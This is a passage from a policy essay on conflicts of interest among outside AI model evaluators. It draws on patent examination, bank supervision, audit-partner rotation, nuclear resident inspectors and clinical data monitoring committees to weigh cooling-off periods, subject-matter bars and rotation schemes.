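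Government AI evaluators resemble drug agencies more closely than private evaluators do. Staff at the US government's centre for testing AI models can be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act for leaking confidential business information, whereas a private evaluator who leaks is more likely to be sued than prosecuted. In Europe, the Hopveus ruling may apply quite directly to AI because it rests on the right to impartial treatment in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter binds all EU institutions, including the Commission when it appoints outside experts to evaluate a model. The AI Office's description of independence mentions only influence by the developer under evaluation, not ties to its rivals. If the Commission acted against one developer on the advice of someone who was also consulting for a rival, the developer could argue that the procedure was unlawful without having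 to show that the advice was wrong.

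## Cooling-off periods and the experience of patent examination

The experts in the Hopveus case were already working for other drug companies when they assessed the drug, so a check at the time could have found their ties. Ines's tie to Developer B began only a year after she tested Developer A's model. A cooling-off period, which is meant for moves like hers, is a fixed time that must pass between working on an evaluation and joining an affected company, or between leaving a company and evaluating its models.

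### Two reasons to make evaluators wait

Cooling-off periods need different rules depending on where an evaluator goes next. A wait before joining the company being tested weakens the evaluator's hope of being rewarded with a job for a favorable evaluation, while a wait before joining a competitor gives the tested company's secrets time to go out of date.

Nadia, who is testing A's model, stands to gain $3,000 a year from a favourable report because it would slightly improve her chance of a job. If the job is at A and she expects to keep it for four years, leniency is worth $12,000 to her. If she had to wait a year before joining, she could still earn the same money a year later. The wait weakens her incentive to be lenient mainly because A may fill the post or forget her report in the meantime. If there is an even chance of that, leniency is worth $6,000 to her.

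For secrets, what counts is how fast they lose their value. If a secret loses half its value every *h* months, the share left after a wait of *t* months is

share left = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The half-lives below are guesses:

| Secret | Time to lose half its value | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release plans | 1 month | 1.6% | 0.02% | Almost nothing |
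| Unreleased capability results | 3 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| A training method | 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |

After a one-year wait, release plans would be worthless to a competitor, but a good training method would keep half its value. Ines in effect waited a year, though no rule required it, and what she remembered still saved B eight months.

The reverse rule, for people who join an evaluator from a developer, addresses only bias. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers February and March 2026. A one-year wait would have kept him from working on the part about OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI.

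### How patent offices keep rivals' secrets

Patent examiners decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. Each specialises in a narrow field, so one examiner often reads the unpublished inventions of several competing companies, much as METR tests AI models from competing developers.

Section 122 of title 35 of the United States Code requires the patent office to keep applications confidential. The office generally publishes them 18 months after the earliest filing date, although an inventor who seeks no protection abroad can ask it not to publish unless it grants the patent. Examiners therefore usually know when the information in an application will become public. AI evaluators usually don't know how long a training method will stay secret, because its developer gets no exclusive right in return for publishing it and may want to keep it secret for as long as possible.

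Confidentiality also limits what examiners can do with their knowledge. Suppose A applies for a patent in January, and in March B applies for one on nearly the same invention. A's application can defeat B's because A filed first, but the examiner can't cite it against B until it is public. An evaluator who has found a danger at A and wants to look for it at B has a similar problem, except that there is no set date when A's records will become public.

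Section 4 of the same title stops examiners from profiting directly from what they read. While they work at the office and for a year afterwards, they can't apply for a patent or acquire an interest in one except by inheritance. When they apply for patents later, they can't claim a priority date, which determines who was first, from before that year ended. Without this limit, an examiner could file abroad soon after leaving and rely on that filing date once the ban ended.

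An equivalent for AI would bar evaluators from buying shares in any frontier developer, or starting a company based on what they saw, until a year after their last evaluation. Unlike a restriction on jobs, it would stop Nadia from trading on what she learned at A.

The ban does not keep examiners from joining the firms whose applications they have handled. A former examiner can't help with an application she examined, but she can work on the firm's other applications. Patent offices are therefore a good place to study what happens when examiners can take such jobs without a cooling-off period.

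### Examiners who joined the firms they dealt with

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked American patent examiners' decisions to their later careers. According to the patent firm Boult, the data covered more than 10,000 examiners and more than a million applications. About 1,000 of the examiners had left to join law firms, which file applications for inventors. The study compared decisions within the same class of technology, since some kinds of invention are easier to patent than others.

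*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient to firms they might plausibly have joined, which an earlier version of the paper, *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (2017), identified by location. The effects were strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions. The patents involved were broader, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests lower quality.

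The leniency extended to individual claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. In an appendix, Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate that examiners removed 1.42 fewer claims from the applications of firms they later joined. All 18 estimates in that part of the appendix are consistent with the main results, though some shrink when the most extreme values are limited.

Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve those they are supposed to regulate, is the obvious explanation for examiners' leniency toward firms that later hired them. But other explanations could account for some of the pattern, because the jobs weren't assigned at random. A firm may hire an examiner because their dealings went well, in which case the leniency led to the job even if the examiner wasn't hoping for one. Firms that recruit examiners may also write better applications.

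The details count against both alternative explanations. Better applications should lead to better patents, yet these patents were cited less. If leniency came only from good dealings with the eventual employer, it should not have extended to other firms nearby or risen and fallen with hiring. But citations are a rough measure of quality, and examiners may have shared something besides job prospects with firms in places where they wanted to live. The hope of a job is still the best explanation for the whole pattern, even if it doesn't account for every extra patent.

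In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue that a revolving door can lead officials to favor firms without any explicit agreement, because both sides can see how firms have treated helpful officials in the past. A ban on bribes or protection for whistleblowers does little good in such cases, since there is no deal to expose.

Patent examination may also be a worse case than most. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) finds that researchers reach different conclusions about different agencies. For heads of divisions at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, the worry was cultural bias. But AI evaluation resembles patent examination in the ways that seem to matter, because evaluators have a lot of discretion over individual cases and the companies they judge are eager to hire people like them.

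The study therefore supports making evaluators wait before they join a company they have tested, and suggests they should know about the wait before they start work as evaluators. The examiners' leniency extended to firms that never hired them, so a rule that applied only once job talks began would come too late. The study is less relevant to evaluators with ties to rival developers. A patent law firm usually works for many inventors, so favouring it does not favour one competitor over another, and Tabakovic and Wollmann did not look for leaks of confidential information.

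### Lawyers who have seen a rival's technology

American courts have a rule that directly addresses what lawyers remember from confidential documents. When one company sues another over a patent, its lawyers may need to read the other side's confidential technical documents. Some of those lawyers also write patent applications for their client and can amend them while they are pending. A lawyer who has seen a rival's unreleased product could therefore word the client's claims to cover it, perhaps without meaning to.

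A judge can prevent this with a prosecution bar, which forbids a lawyer who has seen the documents from working on patent applications in that field for a fixed time. Lawyers call this work "prosecuting" a patent application. The lawyer can still work on the lawsuit and on patents on other subjects.

The leading decision is *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases. Island Intellectual Property had sued the bank, and Island's lead trial lawyer also did patent work for the company. The court accepted that even honest people find it hard to suppress what they have learned. It held that the side asking for a bar must show that four things reasonably reflect the risk: the information that triggers the bar, the activities it forbids, its length and its subject. Financial records would not normally trigger a bar, but plans for new technology might.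 A lawyer can still be exempted by showing that their patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisions on the subject of the lawsuit, and that losing the lawyer would harm the client more than an exemption would harm the other side. The Federal Circuit left the trial court to apply this test to Island's lawyer.

The federal court for Northern California, which hears many technology cases, offers a model order with an optional prosecution bar. The bar starts when a person first sees the protected material and lasts until two years after the lawsuit ends.

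The same order sets out how the other side's experts may inspect source code. The owner puts the code on a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or any other computer. The experts can search and read it but can't copy it to a device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't record or copy anything. They can ask for printouts of short passages they need for court papers, but not so they can read the program on paper. The experts' side keeps the printouts locked up and records who has seen the code. Charnock and colleagues cite this procedure as a model for screening what evaluators take off site.

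The order bars past and present employees of either side or its competitors from serving as experts, along with anyone expected to become such an employee. The other side receives the expert's name and recent employers and can object before the expert sees anything. These rules cover recent jobs, prospective jobs and ties to rivals, which the AEF-1 checklist handles poorly. Such strict rules are workable in lawsuits because far more people can read source code than can evaluate a frontier model.

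### A subject-matter bar for evaluators

A similar bar would let an evaluator join a competitor straight away but keep her off certain work there. For someone who had tested A's model, it might look like this:

| What she saw at A | Work she could not do at a competitor | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model's answers | Planning competing launches | Until A releases the model |
| Internal capability results | Setting research priorities in the same area | Six months |
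| Training records, including failed experiments | Designing or advising on training that uses those methods | Two years |
| Monitoring and safety procedures | None, unless they also revealed training methods | No wait |

The last row is deliberately mild because if B copies a better way of catching misbehaving agents, A loses little and the public gains. A could still keep its unrepaired flaws confidential. A bar on all safety work would also burden evaluators most, since that is the work they are best at.

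The third row would have applied to Ines. She joined B after one year, so she would have spent her first year there on other work and missed the meeting where her colleague proposed the technique. Nobody would then have had to decide whether her hunch came from A's records or her own skill.

Such a bar could usefully apply to METR's autumn team at Anthropic, whose members still remember the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published report. If one of them joined Google next spring, a bar on the redacted subjects would protect Anthropic much more precisely than a ban on working at Google. The bar would also be easy to define, because Anthropic has already identified what it considers sensitive.

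The main weakness is enforcement. Patent applications eventually become public and name the lawyers responsible, so a rival can notice a breach, but nobody outside B can see which meetings Ines attends. B could give A a written statement of which team she has joined and confirm every few months that she has stayed off the barred work. A would still be relying on B's word, although B has some reason to cooperate, because a record of keeping her away would help it if A later sued over a stolen secret.

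Some knowledge is also hard to sort by subject. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as details of how a developer builds its models, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers approach a security problem. Ines could avoid a technique she had read about, but she couldn't easily stop thinking the way A's engineers had taught her to. Most of that way of thinking would probably count as skill under the law anyway.

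### OpenAI's protocols and the rule for bank examiners

OpenAI included conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in the protocols it published for its embedded assessors on 16 November, which goes further than AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. OpenAI benefits from only part of a cooling-off rule. Its secrets are safer if assessors must wait before joining Anthropic or Google. Requiring them to wait before joining OpenAI protects the public from lenient reports, but it also stops OpenAI from hiring people whose work it has just watched for months.

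Transluce's published summary of its agreement mentions OpenAI's right to screen the staff Transluce sends, but not a cooling-off period. A state must likewise consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends, partly to protect industrial secrets, as Charnock and colleagues note. Such screening can catch a job offer an evaluator already has, but not one made a month after the assessment.

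A cooling-off period that applies only to individuals can also fail if the developer buys the whole organisation. If Goodfire had agreed to sell itself to OpenAI, all its researchers could have joined OpenAI at once, so a cooling-off clause should cover acquisitions as well as hiring.

OpenAI's contracts for earlier evaluations treated ageing secrets differently. In sample clauses that OpenAI published in 2025, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure for most information, but lasts for trade secrets as long as they remain trade secrets. One clause forbids evaluators to use confidential information for anything except their work for OpenAI. Evaluators are still bound by that duty when they move to a new employer, but it doesn't delay the move. Ines would have been liable for using what she remembered, but the duty would not have given her time to forget it before she started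 the new job.

Charnock and colleagues point to bank supervision as a precedent for cooling-off periods. Under section 1820(k) of title 12 of the United States Code, senior examiners can't accept pay from a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. The rule applies to those who had continuing, broad responsibility for that bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job. It covers work as an employee, director or consultant, either for the bank or for a company that controls it. A regulator can have violators removed from their new jobs and keep them out of banking for up to five years.

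This rule is a good precedent for keeping evaluators from going easy on a future employer, but a poor one for protecting secrets, because it lets an examiner leave the regulator and immediately join the bank's main competitor. Congress evidently worried more about examiners' leniency than about banks learning one another's secrets. Prosecution bars are a closer precedent for protecting secrets.

### Recruitment, California law and the length of a year

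Strict waits could discourage people from becoming evaluators. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) makes the general point that governments benefit from drawing on talented people in private industry, and that companies want staff with government experience. De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that closing the revolving door can solve one problem but create other inefficiencies. A young researcher might gladly spend two years at METR before joining a developer, but not if she had to spend a year idle in between.

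An organisation could pay departing evaluators during the cooling-off period. If evaluators stay for three years on average and then get a year's paid leave, its salary costs rise by a third. METR might be able to afford that after its recent fundraising, but many smaller groups could not. A narrower rule would cost less. For example, the banking law covers only senior examiners with a continuing role at one bank, and a subject-matter bar lets people start their new jobs at once.

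California law is a harder obstacle, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, with a few exceptions. The state's supreme court applied it to a very similar case in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). The accounting firm had made a tax manager agree that, for 18 months after leaving, he would not work for certain clients he had served. The court struck the clause down and refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. A contract that barred an evaluator from working on one subject would therefore probably fail too, even if it left most jobs open to her.

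The bank rule and the prosecution bar avoid this problem because one is a federal statute and the other a court order. Congress could pass a similar law for evaluators. Until it does, a paid notice period is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban that starts after evaluators leave, because an employer can restrict their outside work while it still employs them. A hiring company can also voluntarily keep a new employee off certain projects. An agreement among developers not to hire evaluators would be riskier, since competition authorities are suspicious of such agreements between employers.

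Another approach, used in auditing law, is to penalise the audit firm instead of the employee. A firm can't audit a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on the company's audit within the previous year. An AI standard could similarly bar an organisation from evaluating a developer for a year after the developer hires one of its lead evaluators. But a developer could then get rid of an unwelcome evaluation organisation by hiring one of its lead evaluators. Requiring the developer to pay for an independent review of the departing evaluator's findings would be safer.

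The last objection is that a year is a very long time in AI. It is for evaluators, who may come back with outdated skills after a year away from frontier models. The cooling-off period needed to protect secrets depends on how fast the field moves. If secrets aged 1.9 times as fast as before, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, a training method that used to lose half its value in 12 months would now do so in a little over six.

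A bar could therefore last until A publishes the method or competitors are known to use it, with a limit of two years in case neither happens. Patent examination works similarly, since what an examiner must keep secret usually becomes public when the application is published. The wait before joining the tested company can't be set this way, because it depends on how long the company might still reward a favour. Tabakovic and Wollmann's study doesn't show how long that wait should be, because the examiners were free to join the firms without waiting.

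## Rotating evaluators between developers

An evaluator who stays in her job can grow too close to the people she inspects, and neither cooling-off periods for those who leave nor rules about shares would address that. Suppose Farah, who tested Developer A's monitoring for two weeks, had stayed for three years. She would have eaten lunch with the monitoring team hundreds of times. When its engineers told her that a gap in the overnight checks was harmless, she might believe them because they had been right before. She would also have approved those checks in earlier reports, so criticising them now would mean admitting a mistake.

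Accountants call this a familiarity threat. Rotation, moving evaluators to a different developer after a set time, limits how long the threat can build and brings in someone with no past judgments to defend. Rotation has hardly mattered in AI so far because assessments have lasted a few months at most. But Charnock and colleagues want on-site assessments to run continuously, which could keep the same evaluators in a developer's offices for years.

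### Rules for auditors and nuclear inspectors

American law has required audit partners to rotate since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. Under the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, section 78j-1 of title 15, the partner who leads a public company's audit and the partner who reviews it must leave those roles after five years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then bars them from that audit for another five years. Other audit partners may serve for seven years and must then stay off the audit for two, according to SEC staff answers that PwC (2003) reprints.

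An audit firm can keep a client indefinitely, according to CFO Dive. When a KPMG partner reaches the five-year limit, another KPMG partner takes over, so no new firm sees the client's records.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978. They live nearby. The commission discourages them from social activities involving plant employees (NRC, 2022). It also limited their stays to three years at first, and to five from 1981. It dropped the limit in 1984, restored the five-year limit in 1988, raised it to seven years in the late 1990s and chose ten in September 2025.

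Staffing concerns drove most of these changes. In 1983, GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* warned that forced moves would drive experienced people away. When the NRC began reassigning regional inspectors to plants, annual attrition among its reactor inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%. The latest extension had a similar motive. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) wrote that requiring inspectors to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill.

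NRC staff argued that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity during a longer stay, according to the commission's internal watchdog (NRC OIG, 2025). One safeguard requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. But the commission's measure of "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which seems to cover these visits, was rated red for 2025, the worst of the three ratings (NRC, 2026).

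### Whether a new inspector finds more

The clearest evidence for rotation comes from restaurant inspections. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) studied inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before, partly because restaurants learned what their usual inspector cared about and fixed that. After allowing for differences in strictness, a new inspector still reported 13–18% more violations than the previous one had on a second visit, probably because inspectors look harder the first time.

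The researchers ruled out regulatory capture as the explanation for the decline. An evaluator could therefore start missing problems as early as her second visit, even if she hasn't grown to like anyone at the developer. A developer could also learn her habits. If Farah, the evaluator, always read the same logs, developer A might improve its monitoring only where she looked.

Something similar may happen in factories. George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah examined 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants and 2,863 product recalls. According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, inspection results predicted later recalls only when the investigator was new to the plant. The risk of a recall rose by 21% after the same investigator's second visit and, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, by 57% after the third. If the FDA tends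 to send investigators back to plants with known problems, those problems explain part of the rise.

Studies of auditors disagree. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese records of corrections that auditors required companies to make to their accounts before publication. The sample covered 6,341 company-years, according to CUHK Business School's summary. Corrections were more common in a new partner's first year, as one would expect if new partners catch errors their predecessors missed. They were also more common in the departing partner's last year, apparently because partners had errors corrected before a successor could find them.

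Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found little such benefit in the United States. They had confidential data on 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of which came at the five-year limit. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners approached the limit, and new partners brought little improvement. This doesn't show that rotation is useless, because almost every partner in the data had to leave by the fifth year, and the study couldn't measure audit quality in a tenth. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline.

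One of their measures did change, as companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived. This could mean that new partners were finding old errors. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, looked instead at when errors entered the accounts, and found limited evidence that accounts audited just after a mandatory rotation were more likely to contain a serious misstatement, especially if the audit firm was also fairly new to the client. A new partner may catch a predecessor's mistakes but miss some that the predecessor would have caught.

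### What a new inspector doesn't know

New audit partners work longer hours in their first year, and Gipper and colleagues found signs that at large clients the next partner shadows the outgoing one before taking over. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* found that audit reports took longer to come out after a rotation. It also found that fees were higher, whereas Gipper and colleagues found that they were lower. Both studies suggest that learning about a client takes considerable work.

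Changing the audit firm is more disruptive than changing the audit partner. In the first year after a company switched firms, the audit regulator was more likely to find fault with the audit. Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, estimated a model in which longer relationships between firms and clients reduce misstatements, and forcing companies to change firms loses that benefit. By analogy, replacing METR at Anthropic with another organisation would probably lose more knowledge than replacing one member of METR's team.

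Nuclear inspectors told GAO that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant. Some said it took a couple of years for the isolated faults they had noticed to begin to form patterns that pointed to deeper problems. An inspector on a five-year posting might therefore spend 20–40% of it still learning.

*Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) reported that resident inspectors below senior rank had been at their current plants for an average of only 1.36 years. The share of all residents leaving the programme each year had doubled since 1994, from 11.0% to 22.3%. Rotation was only one cause, since people also left for promotions and other jobs. But an inspection service that already loses so many people has less need to rotate inspectors to stop them getting too close to the plants, and more need to retain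 their knowledge. The same may be true of evaluation organisations when developers keep trying to hire their staff.

### Twelve evaluators and four developers

Rotation reduces the risk of capture at each AI developer but spreads every developer's secrets among more people, a further drawback that these studies did not measure.

Suppose an organisation has 12 evaluators in four teams of three, with one team at each of Developers A, B, C and D. Every year, each team moves to the next developer. Suppose also that anyone who knows a developer's secrets has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people know them, the chance of at least one leak is

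chance of a leak = 1 − 0.98^*n*

The last column below assumes that an evaluator who quits is equally likely to join any of the four developers.

| Rotations | People who know each developer's secrets | Developers each person knows | Yearly chance that a given developer's secrets leak | Average number of competitors whose secrets someone takes to a new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 6% | 0.75 |
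| One | 6 | 2 | 11% | 1.5 |
| Two | 9 | 3 | 17% | 2.25 |
| Three | 12 | 4 | 22% | 3 |

Before rotating, an evaluator who has worked only at developer A might take a job at A, where her knowledge harms nobody. After three rotations, she takes the secrets of three competitors to whichever developer she joins.

The table overstates the danger somewhat because secrets lose value over time. If a training method loses half its value each year, then after four years the earlier teams' knowledge of A's methods is worth a half, a quarter and an eighth of the current team's, from most recent to oldest. The total is equivalent to 5.6 people with current knowledge instead of 12. If the teams moved every three months, the figure after four postings would be 9.4. Quick rotation therefore spreads more usable secrets, and it also moves evaluators on before they understand the company.

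Moving one member of each team at a time would help with continuity. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of Gipper and colleagues' paper, found more disruption when several members of an audit team started with a client together. In the example, two experienced people would always remain at A. After one move, only four people would know A's secrets instead of six, although all 12 would still know them eventually.

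### The leaked inspection plans at KPMG

Inspectors also know things that the company they inspect would like to find out. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American audit firms, inspects them by choosing some of their past audits and reading the files. A firm that learned in advance which audits had been chosen could tidy those files first.

The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) reports that the agency charged six accountants in January 2018, including former PCAOB staff and former senior KPMG officials. The SEC alleged that the PCAOB staff had leaked plans for inspecting KPMG, and that KPMG partners had used them to review and revise audit files. Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019) adds that the leaks came from PCAOB staff who were seeking jobs at KPMG.

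In June 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The penalty also covered cheating by staff on internal training exams. Reuters' *KPMG to pay $50M for using stolen data, exam fraud* reports that the firm admitted the SEC's allegations, and quotes an SEC enforcement director describing the conduct as "literally stealing the exam". In April 2022, the PCAOB fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. According to PCAOB (2022), this was its largest penalty against an individual in a settled case.

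These leaks are a reason to limit how many people know an evaluator's plans, although rotation did not cause them and the information belonged to the regulator, not to one of KPMG's competitors. An evaluator who hopes to join A could tell it which overnight jobs Farah will test on Wednesday, and could do so before leaving, when no cooling-off period would yet apply. Under full rotation, nine people outside the current team would know how the organisation usually tests A. The organisation could limit the damage by waiting until the morning of each test to choose the records and jobs.

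### Less risky ways to get a fresh look

GAO proposed alternatives to forcing inspectors to move, including giving them a new supervisor every three years and sending them on occasional two-week visits to other plants. One inspector said that visiting other plants helped to answer the question "how 'clean' is 'clean'?" Evaluators have the same difficulty in judging whether monitoring is good enough, but even two weeks at a competitor could expose them to its secrets. They could instead compare their standards by testing the same publicly available model and monitoring system.

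Another option is to rotate staff within an organisation that never serves its client's competitors. Such an organisation might have six evaluators for developer A, three on site and three analysing records elsewhere, who swap places each year. Six people would know A's secrets, and none would know developer B's through their work. But serving four developers this way would take 24 evaluators instead of 12, and evaluators are already scarce. Each organisation would also depend on one developer for all its work, which would give its staff a reason to be lenient, whether they work on site or elsewhere.

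Rotating only the reviewers needs fewer people. Each team would stay with its developer, and the reviewer who reads its draft findings would move to a different developer every year. A reviewer might learn that developer A's monitoring misses a third of its agents' attempts to break the rules without learning how A trains its models. But she could question only what the draft contained. If Farah had stopped checking the overnight jobs, the draft might not mention them.

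An outside reviewer who examines the underlying evidence for one developer could catch more. The Chinese audit study suggests this might work even without rotating the evaluators. Departing partners became stricter before their successors arrived, and a team that expects an outsider to go through its records has a similar reason to be careful. The reviewer should choose some of the records herself and repeat a few tests on site, since an inattentive team's notes won't show what it overlooked.

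This is how the arrangements compare after three years, with four developers to cover:

| Arrangement | People needed | People who know A's secrets | People who know several developers' secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rotation | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Rotation within separate organisations | 24 | 6 | None |
| Fixed teams, rotating reviewers | 16 | 3, plus 4 who have read only the findings | None, though 4 know several developers' findings |
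| Fixed teams, one outside reader each | 16 | 4 | None |

For assessments lasting a few months, fixed teams with outside readers are the best choice, because evaluators barely have time to learn the developer's systems, let alone become too comfortable there. If assessments become continuous, evaluators will eventually have to leave the developer, but they need not move to a competitor. After a few years at developer A, Farah could write test questions or build software for evaluations that use no confidential records, and a newly trained evaluator could replace her after working alongside her for a few months. One more person would know A's secrets, but nobody would know both A's and a competitor's.

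## How clinical data monitoring committees keep results confidential

Even if only a few evaluators know Developer A's secrets, their findings have to reach people who don't. Many large drug trials solve a similar problem with a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts who see the results as they accumulate and tell everyone else only whether the trial should continue.

According to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), some clinical trials have used data monitoring committees since at least the early 1960s. At first, these were mainly trials run by government agencies. A trial's sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, appoints and pays the committee's members. They watch for harm to patients, clear evidence that the drug works, and signs that the trial can no longer succeed.

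### Why the sponsor must not see interim results

Suppose a company is testing a drug meant to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Halfway through the trial, patients taking it have had fewer heart attacks than those taking a placebo, but just as many strokes. If the company knew this, it could drop strokes from the trial's main measure to make the drug look better. It might also have a respectable reason for the change, such as a new study showing that doctors often misdiagnose strokes. But nobody, including the company, could tell how much the interim results had influenced the decision. The FDA warns of biases that "can be neither quantified nor corrected". A company that hasn't seen the results can make the same change without raising this suspicion.

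Interim results also tend to spread. Doctors who hear that a drug is doing well may hesitate to enrol patients in a trial where they might get the placebo. The FDA notes that even someone who keeps quiet may reveal a result through a facial expression.

Early results are also unreliable, partly because each look at the data gives a useless drug another chance to appear effective. Researchers usually accept a result if a useless drug would produce one that strong no more than 5% of the time. If they apply that standard at five evenly spaced looks and stop at the first success, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of passing. Trials therefore set stopping boundaries, which require much stronger evidence early on. Under one common set of boundaries for five looks, a useless drug would meet the first about five times in a million and the last about 4% of the time, which keeps the overall chance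 of a false success at 5%.

The boundaries guide the committee but don't bind it. If a drug's results cross one but the drug also seems to damage the liver, the members can let the trial continue until they know more.

### What happens at a meeting

Before anyone looks at the results, the sponsor and the committee agree on a charter. It sets out when the committee will meet, who may see what, and when it should consider stopping the trial.

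For each committee meeting, a statistician prepares a report in two parts. The FDA prefers that the statistician come from outside the company and have no say in how the trial runs. The open part gives totals, such as how many patients have joined or dropped out. The closed part compares the patients who got the drug with those who didn't. It often calls them Group A and Group B, and the statistician sends the key separately so that a lost report doesn't reveal which group got the drug. The FDA wants committee members to have the key because they should stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and they need to know which group got the drug to tell the two apart.

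The meeting opens with a session that the company and the trial's doctors can attend. They might explain why one hospital's data is late, or tell the committee about a similar drug that has just failed elsewhere. After they leave, the members and the statistician review the comparison of the treatment groups in a closed session and decide what to recommend.

The committee can recommend continuing, changing, pausing or stopping the trial. Its report to the company usually needs only one sentence, saying that the study should "continue as designed". If the members want a change, they give their reasons and the minimum data the company needs to decide. The company makes the final decision. The committee keeps separate minutes of the closed session and normally shows them to nobody else until the trial ends, after which the FDA can ask for them.

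Even a recommendation to continue reveals something about the results. If the committee would have stopped a hopeless trial, the company learns that its drug doesn't look hopeless. But a recommendation that everyone expected with 90% probability conveys only about 0.15 bits of information, compared with one bit for a coin toss.

### Members' ties to the sponsor and its competitors

In 2024 the FDA proposed a replacement for its guidance, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The biggest change for members with ties concerns competitors:

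| Member's tie | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing financial relationship with the sponsor, apart from pay for committee work | Generally none | None |
| Continuing financial relationship with a direct competitor | No specific rule | None |
| Place on the committee for a competing product | Disclose it | The charter says how to identify and consider it |
| Strong views about the treatment | May be unsuitable | Usually unsuitable |

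The draft defines a direct competitor as the commercial sponsor of a trial of a product that competes, or would compete, with the one under test. It therefore treats ties to the sponsor and to its competitors alike, which AEF-1 does not. The draft does not settle whether a committee member may also serve on a competitor's monitoring committee. It seems to forbid the pay that normally comes with such service, yet it also calls for charters to address such service case by case. An evaluation organisation that tests models from several developers is in much the same position as a person who serves on both committees.

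As of July 2026, the FDA still described the new version as a draft that was not in effect, and in September it still listed the 2006 guidance as final. PhRMA, the American drug companies' trade association, wants the rules to be more flexible about conflicts of interest because few people are qualified to serve on the committees (Hayes, 2024, *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees*). AI evaluators also say that few people are qualified to work in their field.

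### The Alzheimer's trial and the hedge fund

Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the safety monitoring committee for a trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Elan and Wyeth were developing together. He also advised investors for about $1,000 an hour through an expert network, a firm that connects investors with specialists. One of those investors was Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital. According to the Second Circuit's appeals ruling in *United States v. Martoma* (2017), the two had about 43 paid consultations, and Gilman passed on confidential safety information from the committee's meetings.

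Gilman's contract and the committee's rules required secrecy. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* alleges that the expert network also told him not to discuss the drug, and that he and Martoma gave the network false topics for their calls. One call took place less than three hours after a committee meeting.

For most of this time, Gilman had only safety data to leak. But in July 2008, the companies chose him to present the final results at a conference on 29 July and showed him how well the drug had worked. He described the results to Martoma by telephone on 17 July. Two days later, Martoma flew to Michigan, where Gilman went through the slides with him.

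SAC began betting against both companies on 21 July. The SEC alleges that SAC's funds sold more than $960 million of the companies' securities in just over a week. By the end of the day after Gilman's presentation, Elan's shares had fallen by about 42% and Wyeth's by 12%. The Second Circuit put SAC's gains at $80.3 million and its avoided losses at $194.6 million.

A jury convicted Martoma of conspiracy and two counts of securities fraud. The judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $9.3 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-SAC fund manager Mathew Martoma sentenced to nine years for insider trading*. The appeals court upheld the convictions. SAC's affiliate CR Intrinsic agreed to pay more than $600 million to settle the regulator's charges, according to the SEC (2013). Gilman settled with the SEC and agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed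 not to charge him, according to HSF Kramer's *US SEC's record-setting $276 million insider trading case* (2012).

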